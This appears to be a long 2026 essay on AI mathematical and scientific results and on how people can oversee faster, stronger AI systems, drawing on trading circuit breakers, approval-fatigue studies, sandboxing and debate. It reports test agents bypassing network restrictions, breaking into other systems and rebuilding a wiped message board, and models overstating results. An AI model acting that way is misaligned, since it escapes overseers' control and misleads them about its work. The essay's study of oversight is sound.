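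Volunteers tried to shorten the Lean code by deleting everything the final theorem didn't use. This removed at most 8 percent, and the shortened version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic released a rewritten proof they had produced with Claude. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) describes two versions, one with explanations for human readers and one made as short as possible. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) follows Sernau's arrangement but presents the argument in ordinary mathematics, without relying on the code.

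The table shows roughly how long texts of these lengths would take one person who writes 100 lines of Lean or reads ten pages a day, 250 days a year.

| Version | Length | One person's time |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | 17.4 million lines | 700 years to write |
| Lean rewrite for human readers | about 300,000 lines | 12 years to write |
| Shortest Lean rewrite | about 76,000 lines | 3 years to write |
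| Claude's unpublished prose draft | about 60,000 pages | 24 years to read |
| Liu's written proof | more than 550 pages | 11 weeks to read |

No research group would have written 17 million lines in six weeks, so the original is impressive evidence of speed and volume. But the shortest version of the proof is about 230 times shorter, and a handful of people could have written it in a year if they had known what to write. According to Jay, the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the original code, and the rest builds the tools it needs, including many established theories that nobody had yet put into Lean.

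Proving the hypothesis required seeing which tools to combine and how, so the amount of writing doesn't explain why nobody had proved it before. Writing a lot may still have helped find that combination, because a system that can quickly work out the details of an idea can try many more ideas.

### Short answers to old questions

Some of the year's other results were too short for length to have been the obstacle. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten grid with points spaced one unit apart has 180 such pairs. Erdős knew of arrangements with more pairs, but conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements in which the number of pairs grows like *n* to a fixed power greater than one.

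In December, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way, and an invariant subspace is a part of the space that the operator maps into itself. When a globe spins, its axis stays in place. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every well-behaved operator on a Hilbert space, a standard infinite-dimensional space, has an invariant subspace other than the trivial ones. The paper constructs an operator that has none. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer checks.

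An expert could type out the five-page proof in an afternoon, so what mathematicians lacked was the right construction, not the labour to write it down. However, a short answer can still come from an enormous search. In an earlier attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic published in August, all 650 of Claude's first-round ideas failed. A second round used about 60 copies of Claude and led to a 35-page paper with a new result on how many of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line, which Anthropic describes as an unintended by-product. According to Scientific American, the staff did little more than encourage the model to keep going.

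The two rounds produced 31 million tokens, or about 23 million words. A fast typist working full-time would need a year and a half to write that much, and a university department could do it in a month or two. Number theorists have certainly put far more thought than that into the zeta function since 1859. People could therefore easily produce this much text, although few departments would spend two months on 650 failed attempts.

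OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, relied more on the number of agents. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that 10,000 AI agents worked on it under the direction of the company's mathematicians. They found a singularity, a case in which the equations break down. TechSpot puts the computing cost at millions of dollars. The group was as large as the group of physicists in AISafety.info's example, and it succeeded. But the agents were copies of one of the strongest models in the world, not average researchers, and they built on a long programme of human research. Nobody has reported how a hundred agents would have done.

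In 1947, the geometer Heinz Hopf asked whether every point on a six-dimensional sphere can be labelled with three complex numbers, in patches that fit together smoothly. (A complex number has the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1.) By 1951, mathematicians knew the answer for every other dimension. In August, Claude, working with Alpöge, found that the answer for six dimensions is yes. An influential 1996 paper had asserted that no such labelling existed, and Kakaes suggests that this is one reason nobody had found it. Experts now think the paper was wrong.

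If most experts think an object can't exist, few of them look for it, and adding more experts with the same training would hardly help. The model had presumably learned the same literature, so it isn't clear why the belief didn't stop it too. One possible reason is that an AI system's labour is less expensive, which may make it easier to justify a week's work on something that is probably impossible. This would have the same effect as being more open-minded.

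### New ideas, and proofs that nobody understands

Mathematicians disagree about how original these results are. Quanta Magazine reports that Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that the unit-distance solution used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but that no human should get credit for the solution itself. A human mathematician's best work also builds on other people's mathematics, just as Einstein took his mathematics from others.

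The Riemann proof draws on so much existing theory that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought it contained more or less everything his field had produced in the last 50 years, in all its branches. Even Alpöge hasn't yet mastered large parts of it. That breadth suggests one way the model may differ from any group of people. Number theorists together know all those methods, but they have to find out which colleague knows the useful one and then explain their problem to that person. A model that has learned all the methods can try any combination at once.

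Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks this might be mathematics' equivalent of move 37, the AlphaGo move that surprised Go experts. Claude's suggestion of √*X* lifts is probably the closest parallel, since Alpöge expected it to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". But we know much less about it than about AlphaGo's move, which came with an estimate of how rarely a human would have chosen it.

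The lack of understanding is easier to establish. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline read as if an insane person had written it, and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading expert on formal proofs, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett also cites Tao's view that mathematicians should now give less credit for finding a proof first and more for explaining it well.

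De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that something counts as a proof only if people can share it and gain insight from it. Whether or not they are right about this, the hypothesis is true and the model helped to establish it. Their argument is about what mathematics is for, so it isn't evidence against the ability of the system that found the answer.

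Much of the difficulty of understanding these AI proofs comes from bad writing, so the difficulty is not by itself a sign of superhuman thought. The draft on the six-sphere was nearly 100 pages long and "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", according to the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid. The mathematician Philip Engel then wrote a clearer account and did enough of the calculations himself to be convinced. The Riemann proof went from 60,000 pages of prose to a book-length argument within weeks. Aaronson still expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct its ideas for themselves, because they work at "biological speeds". If he is right, mathematicians can understand the proof, but slowly. A proof that people could not understand however long they studied it would be much stronger evidence of an advantage in quality of thought, but none of these results has been shown to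 be such a proof.

### The Einstein test

Unlike a proof, which starts from axioms that mathematicians already accept, a new physical theory changes the assumptions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether AI can produce such a theory. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

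The test is attractive because the answer is known and can't be in the model's training data. But 1911 is a lenient cut-off. Einstein published his idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in 1907, and in 1911 he published a paper on how gravity bends light. A model trained on those papers would start with his most important insight. With a 1906 cut-off, it would have to find that insight as well.

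Several groups have trained models on old text, mostly for historical research or out of curiosity. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne trained Ranke-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on 80 billion tokens. Its versions have training cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931.

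None of these models has produced general relativity. When given a few example programs in its prompt, talkie could write some very simple ones, although its training text predates programming languages. In one case it turned a program for encoding a message into one for decoding it by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Michael Hla trained a smaller model, with about three billion parameters, on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of experiments that led to modern physics. It sometimes wrote that light comes in definite quantities of energy, or that gravity and acceleration are equivalent in a small region, but it didn't develop these isolated statements into a theory.

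Such sentences are hard to interpret because the reader already knows the answer. A model that produces thousands of guesses about gravity will occasionally produce a good one, and the reader will notice it. Einstein had to recognise the idea's importance himself and then work on it for eight years. A fair test would therefore make the model choose which of its ideas to pursue.

Later knowledge also leaks into the training text. Libraries record wrong dates for some documents, and modern editors add introductions and footnotes to old books. Despite its makers' filters, talkie could still give some details of the Second World War and its aftermath. Its makers also used modern AI models to teach it to hold a conversation, which could also have introduced later ideas. Even if a model had learned nothing from later text, a prompt that listed only the experiments that turned out to matter would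 help it.

If these models fail, however, we learn little about AI in general, because they are so small. Researchers commonly estimate that training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token. That gives about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations for talkie, roughly a fifteenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and even GPT-3 couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis. Researchers can't simply build a much larger version, because leading models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, and far less text than that survives from before 1911. A model might need that much text to become capable enough for the test, but a dataset that large would have to include later text, which contains the answer.

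### Can language models make the jump?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the difficulty is more fundamental than size. His paper *LLMs can't jump* (2026) starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to a friend. In the diagram, a line rising from experience to a set of axioms represents an intuitive "jump", and logical steps lead from the axioms to conclusions that scientists can test.

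Zahavy relates this to three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a case, as a proof does. Induction finds a rule that fits many observations. Abduction proposes a new explanation for a surprising fact. Zahavy accepts that language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction, and that one might derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that Einstein couldn't have reached those assumptions by induction, because there were hardly any relevant data, or by deduction, because they were the axioms it had to start from. He concludes that Einstein must have used abduction, and that his thought experiments worked because he could imagine the physical sensation of falling. Language models learn from text and have no such experience, so Zahavy calls them "structurally incapable" of this kind of abduction. He proposes giving AI systems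 realistic simulations of the physical world.

General relativity did come from very little data, but it doesn't follow that only a mind with physical sensations could have found it. Particle physicists later reached the same equations without Einstein's thought experiment about a person falling off a roof. Einstein also had other guides, such as the conservation of energy and the form of existing laws, all of which can be written down.

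Zahavy published the paper in January, ten months before the Riemann proof. The proof weakens the division between deduction and creative guessing, though it doesn't refute him, because it uses the ordinary axioms of mathematics. A computer can check a finished proof step by step, but finding one requires guessing which of countless possible steps are worth trying. The rules of logic don't determine the choice to replace repeated zeros with a chain of √*X* theta lifts. If Claude can make guesses like that, the design of language models isn't enough evidence that they are incapable of any such jump. Their ability to find a new physical principle remains untested, because the period models are too weak to settle the question.

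### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

AI research offers a more practical test of scientific judgement because the experiments run on computers and the results are easy to measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research tasks. The model decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while the same coding agent carried them out every time, which separated judgement from programming skill. Claude Opus 5.5 used its experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts.

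This is fairly direct evidence of better thinking, since efficiency here means learning more from the same amount of computation, regardless of the model's speed. It also supports the argument that a good thinker could manage with fewer experiments. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so they probably only passed the experts in the summer of 2026. But eight tasks are a small sample, and each expert worked alone. A well-organised group of the same experts might have done better.

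Models did much worse when they had to invent something. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested whether models could match a recent human method for training AI systems without having seen the method. This resembles the Einstein test, but with a much smaller discovery and full-size models. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the method. The same leakage problem affects models trained on old text.

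Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. AI may do better in mathematics because a proof is either right or wrong, so a model can learn from a huge number of attempts and check whether it has succeeded. A research report has no such test, and a model that overrates its own work will stop too early.

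Leading models also make mistakes that most people wouldn't. Kelly and colleagues (2026) built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that are easy for people but at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on one try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and slightly different versions of each question, they averaged 86 percent. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, and extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with errors on text.

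An ordinary score measures how well a model can do, while the stricter one measures how often it can be relied on. For a mathematical discovery, only the best attempt matters, because a checker discards the rest. The results of 2026 therefore come from the kind of work where unreliability is hardest to see, and they don't show that the same models would do as well in jobs where every answer counts.

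### Beyond any group of people?

Published successes also make AI look more capable than it is, since companies seldom announce the problems their models couldn't solve. The Riemann hypothesis is the best answer to this objection. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's point that people had for decades named it as the result to watch for, so Anthropic didn't choose it afterwards for being easy for AI.

The strongest conclusion is that AI systems have helped solve major problems faster than any human institution ever has. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for seven famous problems. People working without AI solved one of them in the next 26 years, and AI systems helped solve two more in about three months. That speed took quick thinking, many copies of the AI systems and good ideas, whose effects can't be separated using the public record.

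The evidence for a quality advantage in the strict sense is weaker. Mathematicians had 167 years to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but many of the tools that the proof uses are less than 50 years old. They might have combined those tools in another 20 or 50 years. Alessandro Maria Masullo, who has worked alone on a different approach for more than a decade, released a 940-page manuscript on the day of Alpöge's announcement. He says it has serious gaps, but it shows that people hadn't run out of ideas.

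Alpöge chose the direction for the Riemann proof, and OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents that worked on Navier–Stokes. Their work is therefore evidence that, on problems like these, experts with AI can do in weeks what experts without it had not done in decades. The unit-distance result and the five pages on invariant subspaces are better evidence of what models can do on their own. They suggest that a model can have an idea that an entire profession has missed, although any specialist can follow it afterwards.

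## Overseeing systems that act faster than people can follow

The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis could do no harm while people took their time checking it. But many AI systems now also run commands, move money and send messages, and speed alone can let these actions take effect before anyone has looked at them.

### Four steps before the damage is done

To prevent harm, overseers must notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. Oversight works only if all of this takes less time than the harm does:

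time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines people as being in control of a system only if they can stop it in time to change the outcome. If an action is irreversible, they have to stop it before it takes effect.

Suppose people need two minutes to notice a fault, ten to understand it, five to decide what to do and one to act. If the harm takes two hours to unfold, they have plenty of time. If the system becomes ten times faster and nothing else holds it back, the harm takes 12 minutes and finishes just as they come to understand the fault. Extra staff wouldn't help much, because the steps have to happen in order and large organisations tend to react slowly.

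### How many people it takes to read along

A system that writes 1,000 tokens a second, a speed within reach of the fastest services of 2026, produces about 750 words a second, or 45,000 a minute. If each person read 250 words a minute without a pause, it would take 180 people just to read the text, without judging any of it. Reading it around the clock would take about 760 people working 40-hour weeks.

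| What people have to read | Readers at any moment |
|---|---|
| One copy writing 100 tokens a second | 18 |
| One copy writing 1,000 tokens a second | 180 |
| A thousand copies writing 1,000 tokens a second | 180,000 |
| Summaries of those thousand copies, a hundredth as long | 1,800 |

If 180 people each read a 250-word page a minute, they could together read as fast as the system writes. But the system would write another 45,000 words while they read each page, so they would still be behind. Each person would also see less than one percent of the text, so the group could easily miss a problem whose signs are spread over many pages.

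Two people could keep up with a single copy by reading summaries a hundredth as long as the original text. But only another AI system could write the summaries fast enough, and it might leave out the one line that mattered. Overseers could also read pages at random. One person would have a 0.6 percent chance of seeing a harmful act that appears on a single page, but a 94 percent chance of seeing at least one example of something that appears on 500 pages. Random checks are therefore much better at finding repeated bad behavior than at catching a single disastrous action.

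### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets faced the timing problem long before AI agents existed. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) presents the findings of a joint investigation by two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

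At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started an automated sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The firm had set its program to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' fast trading programs bought many of the contracts and passed them back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth some $1.9 billion.

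In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, the fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their total holdings. By 2:45:28, offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than one percent of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Duffy (2010), who chaired the exchange's parent company, testified to the US Senate that the price rose by more than 40 points, or almost 4 percent, in the three minutes after trading resumed.

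The pause applied only to the futures. Many firms' programs had stopped trading individual shares because prices were moving strangely, which left few buyers. By 3:00, more than 20,000 trades had gone through at prices at least 60 percent higher or lower than moments before, some at a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

Nobody could have worked out what was happening during the five-second pause, and the regulators' staff took almost five months to publish their full findings. But the pause didn't depend on anyone's understanding. It gave buyers time to return, and the timing suggests that it helped prices recover, although they might have recovered anyway.

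### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, people at Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in American shares, had much longer to react but still failed to limit the damage. In late July 2012, the company installed new software on its order-handling servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old program for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones. Because of a change the company had made in 2005, the program no longer stopped when it had filled an order.

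The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that from 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old program in an error message. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

The faulty server then received 212 customer orders and began sending out millions of its own. Senior staff soon saw large holdings building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the trading, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. While the system kept trading, engineers searched for the cause and removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which started the old program on those as well.

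In about 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades and took on unwanted positions of roughly $6.65 billion. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the $2 million limit in about one second, so an automatic stop at that level would have prevented almost all of the loss.

The engineers spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand the fault, but they could have disconnected the system without understanding it. The SEC found that Knight had given its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. A rule to stop first and investigate afterwards would let staff act before they understand a fault, though they would sometimes stop the system unnecessarily.

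A legal duty to have good controls wasn't enough either. An SEC rule had required brokers to have safeguards against erroneous orders since July 2011, and Knight's own review had concluded that the company complied. Knight later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Choosing the danger signal in advance

The SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* describes several situations in which stock exchanges now stop trading automatically. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m., all American share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent causes another halt, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the rest of the day.

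Individual shares have their own limits. Exchanges calculate a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5 percent either way for large companies, and prevent trades outside it. If the price reaches the edge of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

These halts are fast because a computer only has to compare two numbers. Nobody has to explain the falling price or make a difficult decision in a panic. As Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, people chose the level beforehand, when they were calm.

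However, the signal has to suit the danger. In 2010 an older rule would have halted the whole stock market if the Dow Jones average had fallen 10 percent, but the average was down only about 9 percent at its lowest point that day. Price bands would also have missed much of the trouble at Knight, because its orders helped move prices by more than 5 percent in only about half of the 154 stocks involved. The size of Knight's own holdings would have been a much better signal.

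An operator can limit how much money an AI agent spends, how many files it deletes or how many messages it sends. It is harder to find a measurement that would detect a subtle flaw in a program or private information in an ordinary-looking message. Automatic halts protect people only from dangers that somebody has thought of and found a way to measure.

### When reviewers stop reading

Many coding agents have used a simpler safeguard, which is to ask the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. The agent waits for an answer, so the user has time to review each action. But people who receive many such requests stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

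Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of these requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command came early in a session and about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests.

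An automated check, in which another AI system reviews each action, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. People caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a human reviewer would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so real users may be more careful. But the decline over a session is hard to explain except by falling attention.

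Surveys also suggest that many developers don't review agents' work closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-nine percent agreed that reading code line by line can't keep up with what agents write, and 64 percent often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed the finished code, 61 percent did the same. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving any trace in the code.

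Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security incident or bad practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much developers used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to check requests less. These are volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and the sample doesn't represent all developers.

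Some approval requests are nearly impossible to judge, however carefully people read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. The paper analyzed 290 reports of problems and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information.

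People seem to pay attention when a decision matters. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, but only 3 percent of its requests for individual actions. Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions may therefore produce better oversight, provided the agent follows its plan.

Oversight could also get worse with time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people who only supervise will gradually lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. They recommend adding obstacles that make reviewers stop and think, rotating reviewers before they tire, and giving them regular practice at the work itself. These measures make an agent slower and more expensive to use.

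### Ways to gain time, and what they cost

A rate limit slows the harm an agent can do. The damage before people stop it is its actions per minute, times the damage per action, times the minutes people need to respond. Suppose an agent can issue refunds of up to $50, its operators need 20 minutes to notice and stop a fault, and the company can bear a loss of $10,000. A limit of ten refunds a minute keeps the loss within that amount. The limit also slows legitimate refunds on a busy day, and it doesn't help when a single action can do all the damage.

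Pauses at fixed points give people time to check the work before the next stage begins. But they slow the work, and stopping halfway can cause damage, for example if an agent has moved only half of a company's records to a new system.

If an agent's actions are reversible, people have more time to correct a mistake before the harm becomes permanent. For example, an agent can save a copy of a file before changing it, or hold an email for an hour before sending it. These precautions take up storage and delay the work. And some of the worst accidents can't be reversed, such as leaking a password to a stranger.

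Operators can also confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed part of a computer where its mistakes can't reach anything important. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing reduced approval requests by 84 percent. But somebody has to reconfigure the sandbox for every new thing the agent needs to do, and a mistake in the settings can leave a way out.

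Review by other AI systems is the only one of these remedies that works at the agent's speed. It takes extra computation and still misses things. If agents attempted a thousand dangerous commands and a check caught 89 percent of them, 110 would get through. People can't follow the reviewer in real time either, so they have to test it beforehand and check samples of its decisions.

Letting users write their own rules in advance may not work well either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Their rules blocked fewer actions that exceeded the agent's authority than case-by-case approval did, and people had explicitly approved most of the ones that got through. Trading halts rely on thresholds that specialists have studied for years, and few users could do similar work for their own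 agents.

### The pressure to remove the brakes

All these remedies slow the work or add to its cost, so a company can gain an advantage by dropping them. The advantage grows as agents get faster because, as in Amdahl's law, the steps that don't speed up take a larger share of the total time. Suppose an agent spends 50 minutes on a task and a person spends ten minutes checking it. Skipping the check saves a sixth of the total time. If the agent becomes ten times faster, skipping the check saves two thirds.

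Many users have already made this choice. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that business customers who use its automated check complete about 25 percent more code changes than others, though keener users may have adopted the check first. Competition discourages anything that makes an agent wait for a person, but it doesn't always work against safety. In this case, the automated check was faster and also did better in the company's safety tests.

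The companies that build AI face the same pressure. The heads of leading AI companies agreed in September 2026 that progress was too fast, but none could slow down alone, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who propose that each company publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check it. Because a company could do this without slowing down, the proposal is easier to accept but would not stop anything by itself.

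Trading halts have survived in a competitive industry because they apply to every trader at once, so nobody gains by ignoring them. Extending them to single shares took a crash and a regulator with authority over all the American stock exchanges. AI agents have no equivalent. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but *Regulating AI Agents* notes that legislators have postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) adds that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. Similarly, in the flash crash, the exchange that paused the futures couldn't pause the shares.

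### Is speed a problem if people can press pause?

A fast system is much less worrying if people can halt it and take their time examining its work. A novelist who wrote a book every minute would be no danger, because readers could still spend a week on each one. The same applies to proofs, designs and programs that nobody has run yet. On this view, overseers don't have to think as fast as the system, as long as nothing it produces takes effect without their permission.

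This reply is right about much of what AI systems do, and it suggests a sensible rule of limiting how fast they can act but not how fast they think.

But reviewing what a system did can take a long time. A system writing 1,000 tokens a second produces about 65 million words in a day, which would take one person more than two years to read full-time. Investigators can usually search for the relevant part, as long as the record is complete and they know what to look for. In a contest, such as defending a computer network against an attack by other AI systems, one side can't stop to think unless the other does too.

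People also have to realise that they should pause a system. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's systems and those of another firm, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. When OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting. The engineers had about two months to act, so the agents' speed can't fully explain the delay.

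## Overseeing systems that reason better than their overseers

Pausing a system gives its overseers time, but they also need the ability to judge its work. Suppose an AI system designs new controls for a country's power grid, and the government spends a year reviewing the design before anyone builds it. Engineers can check the calculations, run simulations and ask the system to explain its choices. But if the design fails only when three unusual events coincide, and spotting this takes as much skill as producing the design did, they may still miss the flaw after a year and approve the design.

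Overseers can also make the opposite mistake and reject good work because it looks wrong to them, as expert commentators nearly did with AlphaGo's move 37. Extra time prevents these mistakes only if overseers can find out that they are wrong.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Many hopes for oversight depend on the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding it. Someone who divides 8,633 by each prime number in turn needs 24 attempts to discover that it is 89 × 97, but anyone can check the answer with one multiplication. If a 600-digit number is the product of two large primes, a computer can check the answer in a fraction of a second, but no published method would let an ordinary computer find them in a lifetime. If all work were like this, people could safely use answers from a system far cleverer than themselves.

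A program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof, however strange the idea behind it. A computer can also check some code completely. For example, a function that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 255 has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a computer can test them all.

Most programs accept far too many inputs to test them all. If a program takes a 64-bit number and gives a wrong result for just one value, testing every value at a billion a second would take about 585 years, and a million random tests would almost certainly miss the fault. A program may therefore pass a great many tests and still have an undiscovered fault, especially if whoever wrote it wanted to hide the fault.

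Plans, designs and research are often harder to check than code. Their faults appear only in use, so reviewers have to predict them from the design alone. For example, a drug may cause harm after ten years, and a new way of training AI may produce a model that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards.

The same reviewers also give less protection as the work gets harder. Suppose they approve 95 percent of sound designs and 20 percent of faulty ones. If 90 percent of a system's designs are sound, about 98 percent of the approved designs are sound. If the system moves on to harder problems and only 10 percent of its designs are sound, only about 35 percent of the approved designs are sound, even though the reviewers' error rates haven't changed.

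Training can make this worse. Developers often train models by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. If the raters can't tell a sound answer from one that only looks sound, they will rate both highly, and the model may learn to produce whichever is easier.

### What a formal check leaves open

A formal proof shows that a precise statement follows from stated assumptions. People still have to decide whether that statement is the one they wanted to prove. Suppose a company asks for a sorting program with a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and a proof checker such as Lean would accept the proof. The company should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

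A formal specification of sorting needs only two short conditions, which a careful reader can check in a minute. Volunteers could likewise confirm that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis proved the right statement, because Lean's library already defined the hypothesis. Stating formally that a hospital's software keeps records private would be much harder, because somebody would have to define who may see what in every kind of emergency. Nobody knows how to write a formal statement that a plan is good for the public.

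The assumptions can also be wrong. A proof that a car's software will always stop it within 40 metres may assume a dry road.

A formal check also doesn't explain why a result is true. For oversight this is usually less serious than proving the wrong statement, because people can rely on a theorem they don't understand. But they may not know what to expect when the assumptions change. Engineers who understand why a bridge design is safe can judge whether it would still be safe with heavier lorries without a new proof.

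People can get some of the benefits of a formal check by carrying out many smaller checks themselves. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person accepts a model's claim only if it passes a series of checks. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries it out wrongly. If those rates are at most 20 and 10 percent, a false claim gets through one check at most 30 percent of the time, and through five independent checks at most about once in 400 attempts. However, users have to supply the two rates themselves, and they may have no way to estimate them for work beyond people's understanding.

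### Debate between AI systems

Scalable oversight methods are meant to let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems, usually with help from other AI systems. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one of the best-known methods, debate, in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question, and each can attack the other's arguments. After a few rounds, a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and chooses an answer. If developers use the debate for training, they reward the winner. They hope honesty will be the best strategy, because a false claim gives the opponent something to expose.

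For example, suppose two models, one of them lying, give different totals for a thousand numbers, and the judge has no time to add them up. The judge asks the lying model for the totals of the first and second halves. At least one of these must be wrong, and the honest model points it out. They then split that half in two and repeat the process. After ten rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up. The judge doesn't need to know in advance which model is lying, because both models can be asked the same questions.

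Few real disputes can be narrowed down so neatly. In Ought's trial with film reviews, judges who saw only one step of an argument missed evidence spread across the whole text. A model might also make an argument so long and tangled that its opponent can't find the mistake, or can't explain it to the judge. Theorists have proposed forms of debate meant to reduce this risk.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early debate experiments, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates about a text did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, researchers gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. But a 2024 study found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently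 beat letting the judge answer alone. So some of the benefit in the experiments with a hidden text probably came from debaters quoting it, rather than from helping the judge follow better reasoning.

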